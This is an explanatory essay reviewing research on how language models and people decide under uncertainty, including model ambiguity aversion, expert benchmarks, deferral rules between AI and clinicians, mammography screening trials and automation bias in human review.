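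One participant, who bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain accounts in almost every round, scored 0.660 for expected utility but 0.928 for the broader family. Others put almost everything into whichever account was cheapest. A rule that weighs the worst and best cases better explained the choices of 42.9 percent of participants, while a single set of probabilities better explained those of 44.8 percent. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above one half, and at exactly one half the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. On average, therefore, people avoided unknown odds only mildly, so a machine that always avoided them would resemble only some people.

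### How models choose

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparks of Rationality* that Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, almost always avoided unknown odds. They had it choose between a known 50 percent chance of winning and an unknown one, matching the expected values of the two options and varying the size of the prize. When it knew all the odds, the same model followed expected values almost mechanically, gambling when the average gain was higher and refusing when it was lower.

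The model's aversion to unknown odds may still have been weak. The two options had equal expected values, so even a slight preference could decide the choice. The researchers had also turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so a slight preference could produce the same choice nearly every time. They could have measured the aversion's strength by raising the prize for the unknown option until the model switched. Switching at $101 would suggest a much weaker aversion than switching only at $200.

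Wording made some difference to these choices. In studies of people, sadness makes them less averse to unknown odds. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act sad, it avoided unknown odds slightly more. When they altered its internal activity in a direction associated with sadness, it avoided unknown odds less, particularly when the prizes were large.

Instructions about emotion had much larger effects on other choices. When the odds were known, a prompt to act fearful made the model refuse almost every gamble, however good. Without such an instruction, a larger model, Qwen3-8B, chose $30 over $20, even though its written reasoning had just ended with the conclusion that it should answer "Indifferent" because it could not receive money. When told to act angry, it answered "Indifferent". A company that gives its assistant a personality could therefore change the assistant's decisions as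 well as its tone.

People are sensitive to wording too. Bini and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which participants first imagine receiving $1,000. Most then choose a further $500 for certain over an even chance of a further $1,000 or nothing. In another version, participants imagine receiving $2,000 and choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most then gamble, although the possible final amounts are the same in both versions.

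Bini and colleagues put questions like this to 12 models from the GPT-4 era and earlier. On questions about preferences, larger and newer models tended to answer more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, compared with one for the older Claude 2. On questions about probability, which have correct answers, larger and newer models tended to answer less like people and more accurately. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. The researchers suspect that tuning on people's ratings taught the models human preferences, while more data and computing power improved their statistics. Telling a model to think like a rational investor moved its answers only modestly towards expected utility.

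Tak and colleagues found that reasoning before answering also pushed models towards expected utility, so the trend towards human preferences may not have continued in reasoning models. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026. To find out how its own model treats unknown odds, an organisation would have to test the model with the instructions it uses in practice.

### Executive decisions

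In urn experiments, someone can check a judgement about the odds by counting the balls afterwards, but conflicts of value allow no such check, so the only tests are agreement and acceptability.

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, tested whether experts accept models' advice on business decisions. The researchers, who work for the company Sovrano AI, recruited 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management. The specialists wrote 413 tasks based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should do. Two specialists graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer counted as a solution if it met at least 60 percent of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general qualities such as reasoning and practicality.

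Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9 percent of the tasks, the most of the six models. GPT-5.5 solved 51.3 percent, and Mistral Large solved the fewest, 18.4 percent. For 33 tasks, the specialist who wrote the task also wrote an ideal answer, which other specialists graded blind alongside the models' answers.

| Answers to the 33 tasks | Solved | Checklist met | General quality | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
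| Experts | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 | 6.1% |

The experts' lead is very large on the checklist but fairly small on general quality. This is probably because each expert wrote both the checklist and the answer, so the answer covered the points they considered essential. A second expert who had not seen the checklist might have missed many of those points.

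The choice of tasks also favoured people. The researchers kept a task only if a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60 percent of its checklist on average. Authors rewrote the task or the checklist until the task met this limit, which took about 30 attempts. Nobody removed tasks that human experts found easy. The blind rankings are stronger evidence, since graders preferred the expert's answer to all six models' answers about three-quarters of the time. They probably show a real advantage for people, but the gap between 92 and 39 percent is a poor measure of its size.

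In one task, the head of a German supermarket chain asked for a one-page memo on whether to expand into Italy. A model recommended investing mainly in automation at home, with a small Italian trial. It argued the financial case clearly but did not mention jobs. The checklist required the memo to weigh the damage that job cuts could do to the company's reputation and political standing, although the request did not raise this. An experienced executive would probably have thought of it, and leaving it out made the decision look easier than it was.

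The checklist also asked for a yearly breakdown of spending and a comparison of labour costs with and without the expansion. A memo could omit these for lack of space, so a low score may reflect brevity as well as poor judgement. The two graders gave the memo 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. They disagreed much more about its practicality, which one scored 5 out of 5 and the other 2.

### Who needs constant care?

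In the EuroExec tasks, each task's author decided what a good answer had to include. Nobody did this in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with the kind of experts who assess disability in Poland. Polish assessment boards must decide, sometimes in a hearing of less than ten minutes, whether a person needs constant or long-term care because they cannot meet their "basic life needs" without help. The decision can determine whether a parent can afford to give up work to look after a child.

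The researchers gave 18 physicians and 17 psychologists fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. Each expert judged ten cases, rating how well the person functioned and deciding whether they needed constant or long-term care. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged two versions of every case, three times each. On average, physicians granted support in 3.67 cases, psychologists in 5.35 and the models in 3.57. The paper doesn't state how many cases the models' average covers, but its statistical tests are consistent with sets of ten, like the experts'.

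The physicians and psychologists rated people's functioning similarly, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about what the rule meant. In interviews, most physicians defined basic life needs as physical functioning and self-care, such as walking, eating and dressing. Most psychologists also included emotional needs, relationships and communication. The models' definitions were mostly like the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also included understanding and communicating with others, but it didn't grant support more often as a result.

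Whether the models matched human judgement therefore depends on which profession they are compared with. Wodziński and colleagues call the narrower reading reductionist and point out that the World Health Organization's disability framework includes taking part in social life as well as bodily functions. That is a serious argument for the psychologists' reading, but it concerns what the boards should value. A board with a limited budget might defend the narrower reading as a way to reserve money for people who cannot feed themselves.

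The researchers also found no significant link between ratings of functioning and decisions about support, among either experts or models, and they call this inconsistency. The evidence for that is weaker, because they appear to have compared each assessor's ratings with the total number of times that assessor granted support. This can't show whether assessors gave support to the people they had rated as worst off. How well someone functions is also a different question from whether they need support, since a boy with severe dyslexia may function badly at school without needing constant care.

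### When consistency is a merit

A machine that treats like cases alike may have an advantage over people, whose decisions vary for reasons unrelated to the case. But a decision-maker can also become consistent by ignoring relevant information. For example, a hospital could always give the last bed to the youngest patient, regardless of how ill each patient was.

Consistency tests can miss this. One participant in Dembo and colleagues' data bought nearly equal amounts of all three accounts in every round, whatever they cost. Those choices scored 0.965 out of 1 for consistency with expected utility, because they fit the theory if the person is extremely cautious. Someone who bought equal amounts without looking at the prices would have scored about the same.

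Helzner measures how consistently a decision-maker chooses, on a scale from random choice to always picking the option with the highest expected utility. The measure deliberately leaves open what the decision-maker values. He tried it on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with insurance claims and urn bets, to see whether the setting that controls a model's randomness changed its score. A model that gave no weight to claimants' hardship could still get a high score if it pursued its other aims reliably.

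A better test would check that a decision stays the same when an irrelevant fact in the case changes and can change when a relevant one does. Wodziński and colleagues tested irrelevant changes. They rearranged the facts in some files, and in others they replaced a photograph of a calm or happy person with one of the same person looking distressed. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models, though the samples were small and the changes may have been too subtle.

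They did not test the effect of relevant facts in the same way. They could have added a note to a boy's file that he cannot tell anyone when he is in pain, then checked whether more assessors granted him support. A model that counted only eating and dressing as basic needs might give the same answer with or without that note. Anyone who checked only whether its answers were repeatable would wrongly conclude that it was reliable.

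In this study, the number of times the models granted support varied more (standard deviation 2.68) than it did for physicians (2.00) or psychologists (2.21). This partly reflects differences between the seven models, so a board that used only one might see less variation. But the models' scores varied little on a questionnaire about their own willingness to admit error, averaging 41.4 out of 45, compared with 29.0 for the experts. Higher scores were not associated with a closer match between ratings and decisions in either group.

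Arnal and colleagues found another kind of uniformity when they had the model DeepSeek v4-Pro grade the EuroExec answers. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, its rankings agreed with individual experts' rankings at 0.47 to 0.51, while the experts agreed with one another at only 0.34 to 0.43. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to exaggerate the differences between good and bad answers. But exaggerating the differences doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't by itself improve agreement between rankings. A more likely explanation is that the model's rankings were close to the experts' average opinion, without any one expert's quirks.

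That is an advantage when experts differ because some are tired or careless, but less clearly so when they differ over what matters. Across both professions, the physicians and psychologists in the Polish study granted support in an average of about 4.5 of ten cases. A model that matched this average would be closer to the typical expert than the two professions are to each other, but it would follow neither the physicians' reading of the law nor the psychologists'.

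## Deciding which cases go to a person

Expert time is limited, so many organisations let software decide the clear cases and send the unclear ones to people. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of Facebook, which used an algorithm to filter out easily recognised inappropriate content and had human moderators screen the rest. This works well only if the software can tell which cases are unclear and people judge them better than it would.

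### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when a machine should abstain comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct answers, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he worked out how the error rate changes as a machine rejects more characters.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. Under Chow's rule, the model therefore abstains when its chance of error, 1 − p, is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The model answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80 percent, answers "no" if it is below 20 percent,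 and abstains in between. If c is 0.5 or more, the model never abstains, because the more likely of the two answers always has a probability of at least 50 percent.

The range changes when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed collapse counts as a loss of 10, a wasted intensive care bed as 1 and a doctor's review as 0.5. Leaving the patient on the ward has a lower expected loss than a review only if his chance of collapse is below 5 percent, and moving him to intensive care has a lower expected loss only if that chance is above 50 percent. The system should pass every patient whose chance falls between those two figures to the doctor.

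A hospital may find it hard to quantify the drawback of having a model abstain. With selective prediction, the hospital can instead set the share of cases that the model leaves unanswered. If doctors have time to review 15 percent of cases, the system sends them the 15 percent in which its confidence is lowest.

Both methods depend on how accurate the model's probabilities are. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. If a model is overconfident about pneumonia but not about heart failure, for example, the threshold for pneumonia could be made stricter.

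### When the person does worse

Chow's rule treats the cost of abstaining as fixed, but somebody still has to decide the case and may get it wrong. A hospital that wants fewer errors should therefore hand a case over only when

model's chance of error > person's chance of error + cost of the person's time

where the cost of time is a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's model errs in 5 percent of clear cases and 30 percent of unclear ones, and that a doctor who reads the same files errs in 35 percent of the unclear cases. Handing the unclear cases to the doctor would then lead to more errors. If the doctor can examine the patient, or knows something that is missing from the file, the doctor might make fewer errors than the model.

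| What the doctor has | Model's errors on unclear cases | Doctor's errors on unclear cases | Total errors, model decides everything | Total errors, doctor takes unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same file as the model | 30% | 35% | 100 | 110 |
| The file and the patient | 35% | 30% | 110 | 100 |

Even when the doctor does better, she has to review 200 cases to prevent ten errors. That is worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong decision is worth more than 20 reviews. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would send the unclear cases to the doctor in both situations, because the model's chance of error on them is above 20 percent.

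*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) makes the same point with skin cancer. A model may be unsure about melanomas that lack pigment and pass them all to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse than the model at recognising them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. If the doctor knows some other illness very well, the model should pass on more of those cases than its own uncertainty would suggest. The paper also proves that giving the model a fixed penalty for each case it passes on is a special case of the paper's approach, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

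Who gets the case also matters. The nurse who wrote a note can explain it, while a senior consultant who only reads it may do no better than the model.

### Training a system to defer

Madras and his co-authors called their method learning to defer. The system has a classifier, which answers cases, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or a person should answer each one. It is trained on past cases, each with the model's inputs, the correct answer and the decision a person made. Training adjusts the system to reduce the sum of the classifier's losses on the cases it answers and the person's losses on the rest. A simpler version leaves an existing model unchanged and learns two cut-offs for its score. Cases that score between the cut-offs go to the person.

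Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the model can choose. Training always rewards the model for choosing the correct answer, and rewards "defer" only on past cases that the person got right. They proved that the ideal solution to this training problem also divides cases ideally between the model and the person.

They also showed why it can be a mistake to train the model first and compare its confidence with the person's afterwards. Suppose an expert is always right about the larger of two groups of patients, and the model is too simple to fit both groups. A model trained on everyone may do badly on both. A model trained together with the rejector, which decides which cases go to the expert, can specialise in the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one.

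These methods require data on which kinds of cases a person gets wrong, and those differ from person to person. One radiologist may be good at spotting fractures but poor at judging the size of a heart, and a system trained on her decisions may send a colleague the wrong cases. Ideally, each doctor would have a long record of decisions on cases with known answers, but few hospitals keep one. Madras and his co-authors simulated their decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain. They suggested that data from many people might replace individual records, since people tend to share some weaknesses.

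*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tests learning to defer on medical images with real radiologists' readings. The researchers believe this is the first such test. They used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read. Because different radiologists had read different images, there was too little data on each radiologist, so the researchers combined their readings into one composite reader. The AI alone was right 92.0 percent of the time and the composite reader 91.9 percent. Ordinary deferral was also right 92.0 percent of the time, no better than the AI alone.

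It did better on two larger collections, where it beat the better of the AI and the radiologists by 4.0 and 1.3 percentage points. But the researchers simulated the AI in those tests by reversing correct answers at random, with a set probability for each condition. A real model may make mistakes on the same difficult images as the radiologists, in which case deferral would help less.

Sun and colleagues got a much better result when the system could also choose to send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's suggestion. Accuracy on the 324 X-rays rose to 97.5 percent, with 38.2 percent of decisions going to the radiologists. One version achieved this with only the name of the condition as input, so it had learned who was better at each type of finding but could not tell a difficult image from an easy one. The result is promising, but it comes from a small collection and relies on a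 composite radiologist, which a real hospital would not have.

Collecting data during use is difficult too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that gets feedback from people only on the cases it passes to them, and only after a delay. If such a system stops sending fracture cases to a doctor, it will get no feedback showing that she has become better at them.

Learning to defer also needs a correct answer for every past case, and disputes over values don't have one. If the hospital wants people to settle such disputes, it needs a rule that sends those cases to a person however confident the model is.

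### Confident mistakes and busy reviewers

Routing cases by the model's confidence misses the errors it makes confidently. In the invented example, 40 of the model's 100 errors were in cases that looked clear, so no doctor would have seen them. A stricter threshold may not catch such errors, for example when the model reads an ambiguous note in only one way.

Doctors could instead check a random sample of the clear cases. A sample of 40 out of 800 would contain two errors on average. That would help the hospital notice that the model was failing on a particular kind of patient, but it would leave about 38 errors uncorrected.

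A person needs enough time for each case she is given. Suppose the doctor who can examine patients errs in 30 percent of unclear cases when she has ten minutes for each, but in 40 percent when she has three. The model errs in 35 percent. Giving her 200 of these cases instead of leaving them to the model prevents ten errors if she has ten minutes for each and adds ten if she has three. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats the loss from deferring a case as dependent on the state of the system, so a case worth passing on when the queue is short may not be worth passing on when it is long.

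A doctor with limited time should get the cases where she would improve most on the model, which may not be those where the model is least confident. Suppose she can see ten of twenty patients. Ten have a puzzling fever, and for them the model is wrong 40 percent of the time and she is wrong 38 percent. The other ten have abdominal pain, and for them the model is wrong 20 percent of the time, but she is wrong only 5 percent because she can examine them. Routing by confidence would send her the patients with fever and prevent 0.2 errors on average, while sending her the patients with abdominal pain would prevent 1.5.

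Handing a case to a person can also affect that person's judgement. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions with no AI, with all of a model's predictions, or with some potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which discusses the experiment, clinicians who were told that the model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model at all. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold using the patients' true diagnoses, with some deliberate errors. A hospital doesn't have the true diagnoses in advance, so its system might withhold the wrong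 predictions more often.

### Breast screening in Germany and Sweden

The largest field tests of dividing cases in this way come from breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged a scan "normal" when it was confident that nothing was suspicious. When it was confident that a scan was suspicious, it warned any radiologist who had just marked the scan as clear. It left the remaining scans unlabelled, and radiologists still read every scan, including those tagged "normal".

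After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They called back about the same number of women for further tests. However, radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, so the comparison relies on the adjustment. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. More than half of the additional cancers were at a very early, non-invasive stage, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the software.

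Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal", 56.7 percent of the total. The software group would still have had a detection rate 16.7 percent higher than the control group's, and 15.0 percent fewer women would have been called back. But radiologists using the software had found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged "normal" in that group, which full automation would have missed. The software's warnings had led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

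The software may have made more than 20 confident mistakes, since that count leaves out cancers the radiologists also missed. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on untagged ones. The tagged scans were probably easier to read, but the tag may also have made radiologists less careful.

The Swedish MASAI trial gives stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for more than 105,000 women. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them detect cancers. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without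 cancer got a correct negative result. An earlier interim analysis found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

ecancer also reports that AI-supported screening reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12 percent. The trial does not establish this. The rate of cancers that came to light between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had set out to show that the rate was not more than 20 percent higher, and they succeeded.

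In MASAI, the software's confidence determined how many people read each scan, but at least one person always did. This is much safer than using confidence to remove people. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* notes that in earlier studies where software took normal scans away from radiologists, greatly reducing radiologists' workload risked an unacceptable loss of sensitivity. MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from the routing, because the software also helped radiologists find cancers.

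Tests on stored images have shown larger reductions in human workload. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for judging how badly a liver is scarred. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring, so the system divided the cases between them. This reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7 to 92.0 percent on the test sets, but the system has not yet been shown to do this as safely in everyday care.

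### The hybrid confirmation tree

A different approach makes no use of the machine's confidence in deciding which cases need another look. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe a procedure for yes-or-no decisions:

1. A person and a machine judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

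The first person judges every case without seeing the machine's answer, so a confident mistake by the machine can now be detected. If the machine is wrong and she is right, their answers differ and the case goes to a second person.

Suppose each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the machine are both right, or if just one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

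accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

The average number of human judgements per case is 1 plus the chance that the first person and the machine disagree.

On the unclear cases in the invented example, the doctor was right 65 percent of the time and the model 70 percent. The tree would be right 74 percent of the time (0.455 + 0.127 + 0.159). It would make about 52 errors in 200 cases, compared with 60 for the model and 70 for the doctor. The doctor and the model would disagree in 44 percent of cases, so the tree would need 1.44 human judgements per case on average. A majority vote of doctors, with a third voting only if the first two disagreed, would be right 72 percent of the time and need 2.46 judgements per case on average.

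The gain shrinks if the errors are not independent. If the second doctor always made the same mistakes as the first, every disagreement would end in the first doctor's favour, and the tree would be right 65 percent of the time, the same as one doctor working alone.

Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing sets of judgements, on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and whether defendants would be rearrested. It was more accurate than a three-person majority vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every set, so an organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done better on these tasks without human judgements. The researchers found that people's errors overlapped with one another and with the machine's, so the second person often failed to correct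 the first.

In *Beyond AI advice*, the same group (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the more usual arrangement, in which a person sees the machine's advice and then decides. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, which together included more than 41,000 human decisions, and its overall advantage was 4.45 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, whereas the usual arrangement never needs one. A hospital that now has one doctor per case would therefore pay for more of doctors' time if it adopted the tree, and only a hospital that now uses panels would save money.

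The tree's advantage depended on the machine being right, which it was 77 percent of the time. When the machine was wrong, the tree's accuracy was 17 points lower than that of people working without AI. In disagreements where the first person was right and the machine was wrong, the second person sided with the first only 47 percent of the time. The cases the machine got wrong evidently tended to mislead people too. A better second person helps, and Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to senior staff, who would then see only the disputed cases.

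A hospital can also adjust the tree to the kind of error it most wants to avoid. If the hospital lowers the probability threshold at which the machine recommends intensive care, more of the patients the first doctor would leave on the ward will get a second opinion. At the extreme, the machine recommends intensive care for everyone, and a patient stays on the ward only if two doctors agree on it.

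Both studies of the tree reused answers people had already given, so nobody in them was acting as a tiebreaker. On a ward, the second doctor would know she had been called because of a disagreement, which might make her more careful or more inclined to move the patient. The first doctor would also have to record her decision before seeing the machine's, to keep the two judgements independent.

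## What happens when a person reviews the machine's judgement

In most organisations, the machine's recommendation is already on the screen when a doctor opens a patient's file. She looks at the case, weighs the recommendation against her own opinion, and accepts or overrides it. She can go wrong at any of these steps, by hardly looking at the file, giving the recommendation too much or too little weight, or overriding it in the wrong cases.

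Her review makes decisions more accurate only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. Suppose the machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability m. She reverses a share s of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

accuracy = m(1 − f) + (1 − m)s

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 percent of the machine's errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of its right answers. If the machine is right 70 percent of the time, her review raises accuracy to 78.5 percent. If it is right 90 percent of the time, her review lowers accuracy to 89.5 percent, because the machine now gives nine right answers for every error. A reviewer who improves accuracy can therefore start to lower it when a hospital buys a better machine, even if she works as she did before.

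### When the pair does better than either alone

Experiments show the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together, which gave 370 comparisons in all. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

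People working with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, an organisation would have got better results by using only the better of the two.

The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by another team, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

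| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the formula. Someone who knows birds will catch many of the AI's errors and overrule few of its correct answers, whereas someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

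In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are mainly about review. The results varied greatly, and the participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors. The comparison is also demanding, because the pair has to beat either the person or the AI alone, whichever scores higher, and an organisation may not know in advance which that will be. When the two are nearly equal, luck helps determine which one scores higher, and this slightly inflates the score to beat.

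The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the pair beat the better party by 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance. The experiments ended before most of today's AI systems existed. As AI improves, it is likely to be the stronger party in more tasks, and review did harm in the tasks where AI was stronger.

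### Looking at the case

A reviewer cannot correct an error in a case she has not examined. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide automation bias into errors of omission and commission. A doctor makes an error of omission if she misses a patient's decline because the system raised no alarm. She makes an error of commission if she sends him to intensive care on the system's advice even though his chart shows he is well.

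The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with checkable answers, such as flying and diagnosis, and aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even a good tool is often visibly wrong. Time pressure and complicated tasks can make automation bias worse, while being accountable for a decision can reduce it.

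Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe a more thorough failure called "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. Someone who uses a calculator, by contrast, hands over one part of a problem but is still thinking about the rest.

In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles that tempt the reader into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. About two-thirds of the participants could consult the chatbot GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

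Participants without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was not. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

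These people overrode about 20 percent of the wrong answers and 7 percent of the right ones. If an AI were right more than about 73 percent of the time, reviewers who overrode it at those rates would lower its accuracy, even if every override of a wrong answer produced the right one.

The figure of 79.8 percent makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was. The people who consulted it were probably those who found the puzzle hard, and its wrong answers were ones that many people give unaided. Participants without the chatbot already got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, and faulty advice raised this to 69 percent. Overall, access to the chatbot slightly improved accuracy, to about 51 percent, even though its advice was wrong about half the time. Accepting a machine's answer without checking can also be reasonable, and Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically superior system may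 be the best policy. But a person who does this adds little protection against the machine's errors, and a hospital is mistaken if it counts her approval as a check.

### Weighing the advice

A doctor who studies the case still has to combine the machine's opinion with her own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists do this with chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Besides the X-ray, they saw an AI system's probabilities for some patients, the clinical history for others, and both or neither for the rest. The AI had only the X-ray and not the history, which contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

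The researchers averaged the opinions of five experienced chest specialists, who had seen both the X-ray and the history, to set the right answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main results cover two broad groups of conditions, one involving cloudy areas in the lungs and the other involving the heart and the centre of the chest.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, their estimates were 18 percent closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent, so they could make good use of information the AI lacked. A perfect combination of the AI's predictions and a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists working alone.

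The average stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain. The prediction also helped when the radiologists were unsure themselves, but made them less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Someone who followed Bayes' rule with a correct understanding of the AI would not lose accuracy on average by seeing its prediction, because she would ignore a prediction that told her nothing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the mistakes that would explain the losses. The formula that best fitted the radiologists' estimates was

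final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26

If the two opinions were independent, both exponents should be 1. The exponent of 0.26 means the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also wrongly treated that evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

These mistakes don't offset each other, even though one leads to too little reliance on the AI and the other to too much. In an invented example, 20 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, thinks it is probably harmless, and puts the chance of the condition at 10 percent. The AI puts it at 40 percent because of the same shadow. Compared with the usual 20 percent, this looks like evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and the formula raises her estimate to 16 percent. But she had already considered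 the shadow, so the AI's estimate adds no new information and she should have stayed at 10 percent.

If the AI had instead been confident that the patient was well, its prediction would usually have moved her estimate in the right direction. Giving it too little weight would have reduced the benefit but done no harm. In the experiment, radiologists who saw AI predictions between 20 and 60 percent raised their estimates on average, although combining the predictions correctly with their own judgement would have lowered them.

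The experiment partly supports the common belief that people add most in unclear cases. Radiologists working alone were more accurate than the AI where the AI's predictions were uncertain, but they lost some of that accuracy when they saw those predictions. A hospital that sends a doctor these uncertain cases along with the AI's predictions may therefore make the doctor's judgement less accurate.

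Agarwal and colleagues used their experiment's data to calculate whether radiologists, the AI or both should read each X-ray for cloudy areas in the lungs. If missing a case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all of them. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, and in most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. However, radiologists who knew they were getting only difficult cases might read them differently than they did in the experiment.

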